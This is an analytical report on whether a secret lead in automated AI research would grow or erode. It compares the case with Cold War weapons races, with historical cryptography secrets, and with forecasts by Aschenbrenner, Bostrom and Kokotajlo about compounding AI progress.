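# Whether a secret lead in automated AI research would grow or erode

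## What a secret lead is and how to measure it

AI research automation means using AI systems to do the work of AI researchers: writing code, running experiments and, eventually, choosing which experiments to run. Several companies are pursuing it openly. Suppose instead that one project, run by a company or a state, secretly got far ahead of everyone else. By the time the secret came out, would its lead over its nearest rival have grown or shrunk?

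History suggests that a secret lead would shrink. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States did. But unlike an atomic bomb, an AI system that does AI research can help build its own successor, so some analysts think a lead in AI would grow instead. Others reply that a lead can grow by one measure while it stands still or shrinks by another. Much of the dispute is about which measure matters, so this report defines the measures before it discusses the arguments.

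### Research that speeds up research

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

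Good's argument needs a machine that beats people at everything, but current versions need only one that can do AI research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner points out that AI researchers do their work at a computer: they read papers, think of ideas, test them in code and interpret the results. AI could take over this job without mastering robotics or laboratory biology. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson narrow the argument further by holding the stock of computer chips fixed. Better software alone gives a project AI researchers that are more capable or need less computing power, and these find the next improvement sooner. Progress is *compounding* when each improvement raises the rate of further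 improvement. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further step takes more effort, and estimates differ on which effect is stronger.

People are still involved in AI research at the leading companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a progress report from September, announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants a full automated researcher by March 2028. For now, its staff set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The intern's performance is also uneven. By November, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model, Claude,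 wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

AI research is being automated gradually, and everyone in the field knows that everyone else is attempting it. A project could still hide how much progress it has made.

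### How much faster

The *research speed-up* is how many times faster AI progresses than it would if AI did none of the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to their scenario *AI 2027*, define their version as the number of weeks of work without AI help that would improve a project's algorithms as much as one week with it. If the answer is five weeks, the speed-up is 5. The corresponding unit of progress is the *year of normal progress*, the advance that AI research would make in a year with no speed-up. A project with a speed-up of 3 makes three years of normal progress in one calendar year. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a decade of progress in algorithms within a year amounts to a speed-up of 10.

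METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, defines a similar number differently. It describes an acceleration in which AI advances as much every four months as it did in a year between 2018 and 2024, or three times the old pace. But METR's measure of progress includes larger spending on computing power as well as better algorithms, so an investment boom could produce the acceleration with little help from automated researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland's comparison is the right one for a lead that supposedly feeds on itself, but it is harder to observe because no company runs the same research without AI to measure the difference.

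Making researchers faster speeds up progress by a smaller factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine AI that makes the coding part of research about 100 times faster, but they estimate an overall speed-up of only 5 times, because people would still have to wait for experiments and interpret the results. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if AI made Anthropic's staff work four times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Claims about productivity inside a laboratory therefore need to be discounted heavily when they are used to estimate its lead.

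Anthropic thinks self-improving AI may start to become a problem when the pace of progress doubles. According to SiliconANGLE, the company judged in its August 2026 risk report that it was still short of that point, though with less confidence than before. The 5- or 10-fold speed-ups in the forecasts are well beyond any that a company has reported.

### Capability lead, catch-up time and lag

In this report, the *leader* is the project that is ahead, and the *follower* is the nearest rival trying to match it. We can measure the gap between them in three ways.

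The *capability lead* is how much better the leader's technology is than the follower's at a given moment. *Catch-up time* is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. *Lag* is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Each project's score is its progress in years at the normal pace. Both projects advance at that pace until July of year 1, when the leader's score is 8 and the follower's is 7.5. That month, the leader secretly automates its research and begins to advance at four times the normal pace, while the follower continues as before.

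| Date | Leader | Follower | Capability lead | Lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, year 1 | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 6 months | 6 months |
| January, year 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 6 months | 2 years |
| January, year 4 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 2 years | 8 years |

Between July and January the capability lead quadruples, but the lag stays at six months. An outsider who looked only at the lag would conclude that nothing had changed. The leader was at 8 in July and the follower reached 8 in January, so January's six-month lag is the catch-up time for July. The catch-up time for January is two years, but nobody will be able to observe it as a lag until January of year 4, when the follower reaches 10.

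If the leader is at some level on date *t*, and the follower reaches that level on date *t* + *c*, then *c* is both the catch-up time on date *t* and the lag on date *t* + *c*. Measuring today's lag therefore shows how long an earlier lead took to close, but how long today's lead will take to close has to be forecast.

The last column of the table is based on the strong assumption that the follower never speeds up. Suppose instead that the follower, like the leader, automates its research on reaching 8 and gets the same speed-up. January's catch-up time, the time the follower takes to go from 8 to 10, is then six months instead of two years, even though the capability lead is the same. Much of the argument over secret leads is about which of these two assumptions is realistic.

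The two measures also differ in real figures. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated both the lag (the "backward-looking gap") and the catch-up time (the "forward-looking gap") for Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on July 16, 2026. Kimi K3 scored about 155.5 on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. American models had passed that level between 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier, which is the lag. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, scored about 161. If Moonshot kept to its own trend, it would reach 161 in late December, for a catch-up time of about 8.6 months from the April announcement. The trend for Chinese models as a group implied 11 months. These are extrapolations from short trends and could easily be off by some months. Even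 so, Mythos Preview had no effect on the measured lag, because Kimi K3 scored well below it, and the lag would still have been about five months if Mythos Preview had been twice as far ahead.

The 5.5-point gap between the two models also doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time. Scaling01 estimates that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year and Moonshot 13.8. At those rates, gaining 5.5 points would take Anthropic under three months and Moonshot nearly five. Saying that one project is "six months ahead" therefore means little without specifying whose rate of progress is being used.

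The size of a measured lead also depends on what the score measures. On a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scaling01 found a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. That index gives more weight to short coding jobs and everyday agent tasks. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it keeps for internal use. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well the model could substitute for the company's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the general index understates the model's ability, since Anthropic may not have bothered to give an internal tool a full range of skills. The research test is more relevant here because if a lead compounds, it does so through the leader's ability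 to do AI research. A developer with a one-month lead in general ability could have a much larger lead in research ability.

### When the secret ends and when the lead ends

Rivals may not know how the leader did something, or they may not know that anyone has done it. They may learn one of these long before the other, and the leader can still be ahead after they have learned both.

Model 2 is a clear case of competitors knowing that a model exists but not how it was made. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff use the model heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company has no plans to release it. Competitors also know roughly how good it is, but they cannot use it or train their own models on its answers.

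With Mythos Preview the existence of the model was itself a secret for a while. Anthropic's employees had access from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the announcement, although scaling01 cautions that the February version may not have been the final one. If the forecasts above are roughly right, the lead outlasted that secret by most of a year. The method can leak early too. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, observes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. (A decisive strategic advantage is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.)

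A lead can also end while the leader's secret is still intact. A follower may work out the method independently and keep quiet about it, and the leader may then go on acting as though it were ahead.

So a short-lived secret does not imply a short-lived lead, and the atomic case should count as evidence about leads only once we separate how long the secret lasted from how long the lead lasted. The two are still related, because followers who learn that something works know where to put their effort. scaling01 lists this among the possible reasons why catching up is easier than going first. While the secret holds, outsiders also misjudge the size of the lead, because they can compare only the models they know about. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 seemed so close partly because American companies were holding back their best models.

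The traditional view is that leads erode, because many projects advance side by side and trade, theft and imitation spread whatever the leader finds. Kokotajlo's 2019 essay defends the opposite view, that a leader which keeps its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's public ones will pull further ahead, especially if discoveries speed up further discovery. Kokotajlo reversed his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), concluding that such a lead would grow in capability but stay the same length in time, or become shorter if most of the leader's progress came from public discoveries.

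## Secret leads erode: the record from the atomic bomb to Sputnik

The belief that secret leads erode comes mostly from the Cold War. In the best-known technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union, the country that was behind caught up within about four years, and usually sooner.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | US, July 16, 1945 | USSR, August 29, 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
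| Hydrogen bomb, any design | US, November 1, 1952 | USSR, August 12, 1953 | 9 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, two-stage design | US, November 1, 1952 | USSR, November 22, 1955 | 3 years |
| Intercontinental missile | USSR, August 21, 1957 | US, November 28, 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | USSR, October 4, 1957 | US, January 31, 1958 | 4 months |

Each gap is the time between the leader's first success and the follower's. In the nuclear races, the leader tried hard to keep its methods secret and still lost its lead within a few years.

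### The atomic bomb

After the Trinity test in New Mexico, American officials and scientists argued for four years about when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. The historian Gordin collects their forecasts, which ranged from two years to never, in *How Long Until Armageddon?* General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime Manhattan Project that built the American bomb, gave three estimates within three months in 1945: seven to ten years, five to twenty, and fifteen to twenty. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz settled on five years in 1946. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) told President Truman that a Soviet bomb was remotely possible by mid-1950 and most likely in mid-1953. The Soviets tested their first bomb about ten months before the earlier date.

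People who knew more secrets tended to make worse forecasts of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. Groves knew that the United States and its allies had quietly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium, and he expected shortages and a ruined economy to hold the Soviet Union back. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles but underestimated Stalin's willingness to force the whole economy toward the bomb at the expense of an impoverished population. The physicists, who had thought mainly about the physics, came closer to the right date partly by luck.

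The CIA's analysts also put too much faith in the uranium shortage. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes reports from 1947 that a chemical plant in the Soviet zone of Germany was producing 30 tons of distilled calcium a month for the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. The only plausible use for that much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and the shipments implied as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts instead trusted prewar geological surveys, which implied that the Soviet Union didn't have the ore. Like Groves, they thought the American lead would last years longer than it did.

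Soviet spies shortened the American lead. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and chose to copy the design for its own first test.

Estimates of the time this saved vary by a factor of four or so. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union one to two years, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a November 1950 newspaper report. Congressional staff put the saving from Fuchs and three others at 18 months or more in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951). Both estimates came from American officials long before the Soviet archives opened. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarizing historian David Holloway's book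 on the Soviet project, gives his view as "months or even years". History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years. Some of the saving came from quite small details. A writer in The New York Review of Books thinks the spies' information on plutonium metallurgy must have spared Soviet scientists months of trial and error.

If Fuchs saved the Soviet Union six months to two years, then without him it would have tested its bomb between early 1950 and the summer of 1951. The American lead would have lasted four and a half to six years, so theft shortened it by a tenth to a third. Even the later date is two years before the date the CIA thought most likely.

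The Soviet Union also got help without spies when the destruction of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, showed everybody that an atomic bomb could work. Steury calls the advantage of knowing this for certain "incalculable". Hiroshima also gave Stalin a reason to hurry. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway estimates that the Soviet project had about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. That May, its leaders were asking for 400 more. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in some capacity.

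The bomb's existence stayed secret for only three weeks after Trinity, but the American lead lasted another four years. Soviet leaders had received good evidence much earlier. In October 1941, a British scientific report reached Moscow, concluding that a uranium bomb was feasible within a few years. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and later the bomb project, suspected a trap. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb almost eight years after the report arrived.

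Most of the later delay was industrial. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Its ore often contained 1 or 2% uranium, according to Steury, while the United States had a near-monopoly on ore containing 50% or more. About half of the 600,000 workers were mining uranium or looking for it. After the war, Soviet investigators found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, reckoned that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, about as much time as many people credit Fuchs with saving. Problems then closed the first plutonium-producing reactor for a year. The test shocked Washington by coming early, but it came two years after the 1947 date Kurchatov had originally promised.

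Gordin points out that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which took three and a half years. The Soviet Union took four years from Hiroshima, even though it had the American design. This is evidence against the idea that followers are always much faster than leaders. The American lead lasted about as long as the Soviet Union, a determined dictatorship, needed to build a nuclear industry. A rival that already had mines and reactors could have caught up sooner. Leading AI companies are closer to that position than the Soviet Union was in 1945, because they already have large data centers and research staffs.

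### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, gets its energy from fusing light atoms as well as splitting heavy ones. In the spring of 1951 the American scientists Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out a two-stage design in which a fission bomb goes off inside a heavy casing and its radiation compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel. Designers can make such a bomb almost as powerful as they like. The first test of the principle, called Mike, released the energy of more than 10 million tons of TNT.

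Nine months later the Soviet Union tested RDS-6s, which its designers called the *Sloika*, or layer cake. Chemical explosives compressed alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, and the bomb yielded the equivalent of 400,000 tons of TNT. *The secret of the Soviet Hydrogen Bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) explains that American experts have usually refused to call it a true hydrogen bomb, because it had only one stage and chemical explosives could not compress a much larger version well enough. By mid-1954 Soviet scientists had realized that it would be hard to get more than half a million to a million tons from a deliverable Sloika without costly tritium. By the stricter American standard, the Soviet Union did not catch up until it tested RDS-37, a two-stage bomb that yielded 1.6 million tons even though its designers had deliberately halved its power.

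Both dates are defensible. Mike was an 80-ton experimental apparatus with a refrigeration plant, and nobody could have used it as a weapon. RDS-6s weighed about 4.5 tons and could be dropped from an aircraft. Both got roughly four-fifths of their energy from fission. The Soviet Union was arguably the first to have a usable bomb with a substantial thermonuclear reaction, and J. Carson Mark, an American weapons designer, saw no reason not to call RDS-6s a hydrogen bomb. The nine-month figure seems better for a government worried about losing a city, and the three-year figure for comparing the two countries' mastery of the technology. Anyone who uses this race to forecast how long leads last will get an answer four times as long with the three-year figure.

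The gap in ideas was also about three years. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* dates the Soviet discovery of the two-stage principle to March and April 1954. Goncharov worked on RDS-37 himself and is plainly proud of it, but he also had access to archives closed to foreign scholars.

Spies helped the Soviet Union much less with the hydrogen bomb than with the atomic bomb. In 1948 Fuchs gave it a design that used radiation to compress fusion fuel, which looks valuable in hindsight. But Soviet physicists thought the design too complicated, kept it as a backup and never analyzed it. They spent years on the "Tube", their version of an earlier idea of Teller's, and abandoned it only around the beginning of 1954. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, concludes from Goncharov's evidence that Fuchs's material did not provide a workable design. That supports what Bethe argued in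 1952, when Teller was warning that Fuchs might have put the Soviet Union ahead. Wellerstein and Geist likewise find nothing in the declassified documents to suggest that a spy supplied the two-stage bomb. Even after developing their own, Soviet scientists weren't sure that the American bombs worked the same way.

A leaked idea can therefore go unused in a rival's files for six years because nobody there knows which of the leaks is the good one. In this case, even the Americans did not see the idea's importance until 1951.

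Public events helped the Soviet project more. By mid-1949 its scientists had recommended work on a hydrogen bomb, but officials put off the decision. Then, on January 31, 1950, Truman announced that the United States would pursue one. The Soviet government approved its own program within four weeks. Soviet scientists learned almost nothing, by contrast, from the Mike test. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the scientists did not know how powerful the explosion was and weren't certain it was thermonuclear.

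According to Goncharov, news of the American Bravo explosion of March 1, 1954, convinced Soviet physicists that an efficient design existed. They had already given up on the Tube design, and they knew that a single-stage bomb could not account for such an explosion. That left a two-stage bomb, and within about two months they had worked out how to drive the second stage with radiation.

The Soviet two-stage bomb came partly from work done before Bravo. On January 14, more than six weeks before that test, the physicists Yakov Zel'dovich and Andrei Sakharov sketched a two-stage bomb for their superiors. Their design lacked only the radiation mechanism, and they had little confidence that it would work. Knowing that a problem has a solution probably helps most when a follower already has nearly everything else needed to solve it. Soviet scientists had the fuel, the calculating methods and several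 years' practice with the Sloika, and they went from the principle to a tested bomb in about 20 months.

### Sputnik and a longer list of races

The Soviet Union led in space. It launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on October 4, 1957, and the United States followed with Explorer 1 just under four months later. This gap is weak evidence about how fast a secret spreads, because the two countries were running parallel programs that were close together. In the summer of 1955, both governments had announced plans to launch satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a scientific program that ran from 1957 to 1958, and each had rockets well under way.

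The race for intercontinental missiles is more informative, because the Soviet Union had the lead and then failed to use it. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that draws on the memoirs of the former nuclear analyst Daniel Ellsberg, recounts that after the early Soviet tests, the Air Force and the CIA predicted several hundred Soviet missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. In 1961 a new estimate put the number at four, against about forty American ones, because Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 not to build many missiles. The United States had gone from 15 months behind to having about ten times as many missiles, while many of its analysts believed it was losing. Groves had made the opposite mistake by overestimating the American lead.

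Chapter 5 of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes a wider comparison, listing the years in which various countries first acquired six strategic technologies. The gap between the first country and the second was four years for the fission bomb, about a year each for the hydrogen bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile, and five years for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. Both superpowers put a person into space in 1961. Bostrom infers that the nearest competitor usually trails by a few months to a few years. He compares this gap with the time AI might take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took days or weeks, a lead of a few months would be enough for one project to complete the transition before another began it.

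The table involves judgment calls, such as counting the Sloika as a hydrogen bomb and recording only calendar years. It also shows that countries further behind took much longer to catch up. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, about 15 years after Mike. Yet a follower can start very late and still advance faster than the leader did. China went from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb in under three years, while the United States took more than seven.

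### How long do secrets keep?

Weapons tests show when a rival caught up, but not when it first learned the relevant secrets. The usual source on that question is a report to the Pentagon by the Defense Science Board (1970), whose task force on secrecy was chaired by Seitz and included Teller. In an often-quoted finding, the task force concluded that classified information is unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years and that one year is a more reasonable assumption.

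The same report also gives a longer estimate. When the Pentagon asked how long secrets would hold, the task force guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average, but it advised against relying on more than one year for vital information. The two passages can be reconciled if one year is a cautious planning rule and five years is a guess at the average. Both figures are the judgment of experienced people, and the task force offered no data set to support them. Its members thought the government classified far too much, and they were arguing for the Pentagon to cut the volume of classified technical information by as much as 90%.

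The task force's reasoning is more useful than its numbers. It thought capable scientists could often rediscover technical information once they decided it was worth the trouble. It noted that Britain and China had developed hydrogen bombs despite the elaborate secrecy of both superpowers. It said neither was "long delayed", which understates China's delay. It considered detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques more worth protecting than research results.

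The task force also believed that secrecy slowed the country that practiced it. It said the American lead in microwave electronics and computing had grown after the government released its wartime research in 1946. Classified laboratories were also having more and more trouble recruiting the best scientists. A secret project gives up outside criticism and some outside talent, and these losses must be subtracted from whatever it gains by denying ideas to its rivals.

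Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, disagreed that secrets are short-lived, saying in 1948 that the claim flew "in the face of the facts". His example was a method of detecting submarines that the United States had worked on for years and kept secret during the war. *Security Classification of Information*, a guide in the online library of the Federation of American Scientists, presents Bush's view alongside the task force's. It also offers a simple model in which the chance that a secret reaches an adversary rises in proportion to the number of people who know it. For careless conversation, the chance may rise with the square of that number, because each person has more colleagues to talk to. On this model, a small group could keep a secret for a long time. The atomic bomb was harder to keep secret. Dean thought that about 150 people in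 the United States knew how to make one, and tens of thousands of others had worked on some part of it.

*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield 1985) surveyed 100 American firms in 13 manufacturing industries about how soon rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process, and how soon they learned in detail how it worked. Rivals generally learned of the decision within 12 to 18 months and the details within about a year. The information spread through employees who changed jobs, informal contacts among engineers, suppliers, customers, patents and reverse engineering. Manufacturing processes tended to leak more slowly than products, probably because customers can take a product apart but never see the process. An AI system that a company uses only for its own research is more like a process than a product.

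Mansfield's survey relies on what firms believed about their competitors, and the secrets were ordinary commercial ones, guarded far less closely than those of a weapons laboratory. It also measures only the spread of information, and a rival that has the information must still develop the product. In an earlier study of 48 product innovations, *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner found that imitators needed on average about 70% of the innovator's time and 65% of its costs. If a firm spent three years developing a product, a rival would typically need about two years to copy it, so the firm could keep a lead of about three years even if the information leaked after one.

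### Leads that lasted

Cryptography has the best examples of secrets that lasted. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ said nothing publicly about this work until 1997.

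By then the technique, known outside GCHQ as public-key cryptography, was protecting commerce on the internet. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published the idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had announced the equivalent of Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ kept its secret for 27 years, but its lead lasted about six years for the basic idea and two to four for the working methods. The lead eroded entirely through independent discovery, in close to the time the Soviet Union took to match the American atomic bomb.

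Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret longer. It is a way to attack a cipher by encrypting pairs of slightly different messages and studying how the differences affect the output. By 1974, IBM's researchers knew of the technique and were designing a cipher to resist it. That cipher became the US government's Data Encryption Standard. Don Coppersmith, one of the researchers, explained in 1994 that IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the National Security Agency, which feared that the United States would lose its advantage in cryptography if the technique were published. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990.

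That is a lead of about 16 years in a subject that requires no mines or factories. Outsiders even had a clue, because the cipher was public and people wondered about its unexplained design choices. But few academics worked on cryptography in the 1970s, and few people knew the secret. The 16 years is also only the lead over researchers who publish. Soviet codebreakers may have found the technique much earlier and kept it secret.

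Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) make a more general case for durable leads in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, arguing that weapons have become harder to copy as they have become more complex. Before the First World War, Germany matched HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, within a few years. China has had far more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive cyber espionage. Engineers learn much of what matters through practice, and that knowledge is spread across large organizations that have solved thousands of small problems, so a spy can't steal it by copying files.

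If Gilli and Gilli are right, a modern lead would last longer than the lead in the atomic bomb did, even against a rival with stolen plans. It is less clear how far their argument applies to AI. A rival who steals the plans for a jet engine still needs special alloys and workers who know how to shape them, while a thief who copies the files of a trained AI model has the model. The theft would not give the thief the skill to build the next one, unless the stolen model could do much of that work.

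### Which leads we hear about

The Cold War races are an unrepresentative sample. Historians remember them because two powerful states both cared intensely about winning, and a determined rival is what erodes a lead. Nazi Germany had some of the world's best physicists but decided in 1942 not to attempt a full bomb program. Holloway mentions an estimate that its whole project employed about a thousand people. If Germany had been America's only competitor, the atomic lead would have lasted much longer than four years, and it would not appear in lists of close races.

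*Are you really in a race?* describes other contests in which one side was barely competing. In the mid-1950s the United States expanded its bomber fleet to more than 2,500 aircraft, partly out of fear of a large Soviet fleet. In 1956 the Soviet Union had about 30 of the long-range bombers that the United States feared, and they could not reach the continental United States. In the 1970s the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons program, partly because it assumed that the United States was cheating on the treaty that banned such weapons. The United States had already shut down its program. By averaging the gaps in famous races, we can estimate how quickly leads erode when the follower makes an all-out effort, but not how often followers make one.

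Secrecy also distorts the sample. Lists of past secrets omit any that never came out, and we know of GCHQ's work only because the agency eventually chose to talk about it. We should therefore suspect that the usual lists contain too few long-lived secrets. There is some bias the other way, since historians rarely record a secret lead that vanished after six weeks. Wartime codebreaking, I. J. Good's own field, stayed hidden for decades, so the missing cases are not all trivial.

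The bias toward determined rivals may matter less than usual for AI research. Several companies are already trying to automate their research as fast as they can, and the United States and China are both watching closely, so a hidden leader would face followers more like Stalin's Soviet Union than wartime Germany. These followers would not need a Hiroshima to make them start, but they would lack the proof, which Hiroshima and Bravo provided, that a particular goal was within reach. Weapons states test their weapons, and the tests are hard to hide, but a company could use an automated researcher in its own data centers for months without any comparable event.

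Even a better sample of Cold War technologies would differ from automated AI research in another way. Having an atomic bomb did not make American physicists any faster at designing the next weapon. To stay ahead, the United States had to keep making discoveries at the ordinary human pace, and the Soviet Union could match that pace. The Defense Science Board allowed for an exception when it warned that a lead would be "transitory unless each advance is followed by another".

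## The case that a hidden lead in AI research would grow

People who expect a hidden lead in AI research to grow think that AI itself would supply the steady run of advances that the Defense Science Board thought a lasting lead required. Their argument has four steps:

1. An AI system that does AI research helps build a better system, which does the research better still.
2. While the leader keeps the system to itself, only the leader's research speeds up.
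3. Rivals cannot copy a model that they cannot use. In particular, they cannot train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation.
4. The leader can convert its progress into money, chips and security, which speed up its research further and protect the secret.

Few people accept this whole argument without reservation. Its proponents differ a good deal in how fast they expect AI to improve and how much secrecy their versions require.

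### Bombs do not design bombs

An automated researcher would do some of the thinking needed to design its successor. The atomic bomb only supplied a component of the hydrogen bomb, and Teller and Ulam had to think of the design themselves.

The nuclear analogy for research that speeds itself up is the reactor, not the bomb. As AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* explains, adding fissile material to a pile does very little until the pile reaches a critical mass. The chain reaction then proceeds much faster than people assembled the pile. AI might similarly contribute little to its own improvement until it is good enough, and then contribute a great deal. The analogy illustrates the idea but is not evidence that AI research has a critical mass.

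In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner draws a different lesson from the atomic bomb. He thinks the hydrogen bomb, which made a single weapon another thousand times more powerful within seven years, was arguably at least as important as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. He expects a comparable step in AI, from systems about as capable as people to systems far more capable, and thinks it would probably take a year or less because AI would be doing the research.

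Each year, better algorithms have roughly tripled what a given amount of computing power can do, so a decade at that rate would multiply it by about 100,000. In 2024, a few hundred people at a leading company worked on these algorithms. Aschenbrenner calculated that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, soon at many times human speed. Although that is something like a million times the research effort, he forecasts only a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into a year.

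He discounts so heavily because all those researchers would have to share the same computing power for their experiments, which he considers the most important bottleneck. But he argues that automated researchers would waste less of it, because they would catch bugs before running anything, choose experiments better and test more ideas at small scale. People at AI companies agreed with him that avoiding bugs and uninformative experiments would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. This was an informal poll of colleagues, which is weak evidence for a number on which the whole forecast depends.

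Aschenbrenner also allows for a gradual start, because the last tenth of a researcher's job may be the hardest to automate. In his slower scenario, AI makes research 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026 or 2027, at least 3 times as fast a year later and at least 10 times as fast a year after that. Anthropic's judgment in August 2026 that it had not yet reached a doubling is consistent with the start of this schedule, but also with the tenfold stage never coming.

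### Why the rest of the world might not keep up

*Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), an online reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on strategic advantage, includes an objection by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that new technologies normally spread. A small group with an advantage still does less research than everyone else combined, and it usually earns more by selling its technology than by keeping it to itself. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same arithmetic, a project that spends $20 billion would have to become about 500 times as productive. Anyone who expects a different outcome from AI therefore has to explain why AI is unlike other technologies.

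Bostrom's explanation is the speed of the transition. If progress is accelerating, a second project that begins its own rapid improvement only slightly after the leader could still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Bostrom also lists factors that would widen or narrow the gap, such as how quickly ideas spread, whether governments seize the winnings and whether AI can keep a project's members loyal. Grace cautions that until an AI system does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. On this view, the leader would not pull away until fairly late.

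Kokotajlo's 2019 essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that one project could get far ahead even without a sudden jump. It accepts Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. The project would only need to use everyone's public discoveries while keeping its own secret, so it could pull ahead without out-researching the world.

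Suppose ten projects each make ten discoveries a year. Nine publish everything and the leader publishes nothing. After a year the leader knows all 100 discoveries, while the others know only the 90 they made between them. After three years the gap has grown from 10 discoveries to 30. If knowing more also makes a project discover faster, as Kokotajlo expects, the gap grows even faster.

In this example, hoarding without compounding builds a lead slowly. The nine rivals together produce 90 discoveries a year, so they could make up the missing ten in about six weeks. But if the leader made half of all discoveries, a year of hoarding would put it a year ahead. Hoarding therefore works better when research is more concentrated. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that perhaps a thousand people inside the leading companies did most of the work on frontier algorithms, which would make that research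 very concentrated, though not in one company.

The leader can learn from its followers. In January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its efficient models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that he expected American companies to soon apply any of DeepSeek's improvements they had not already found.

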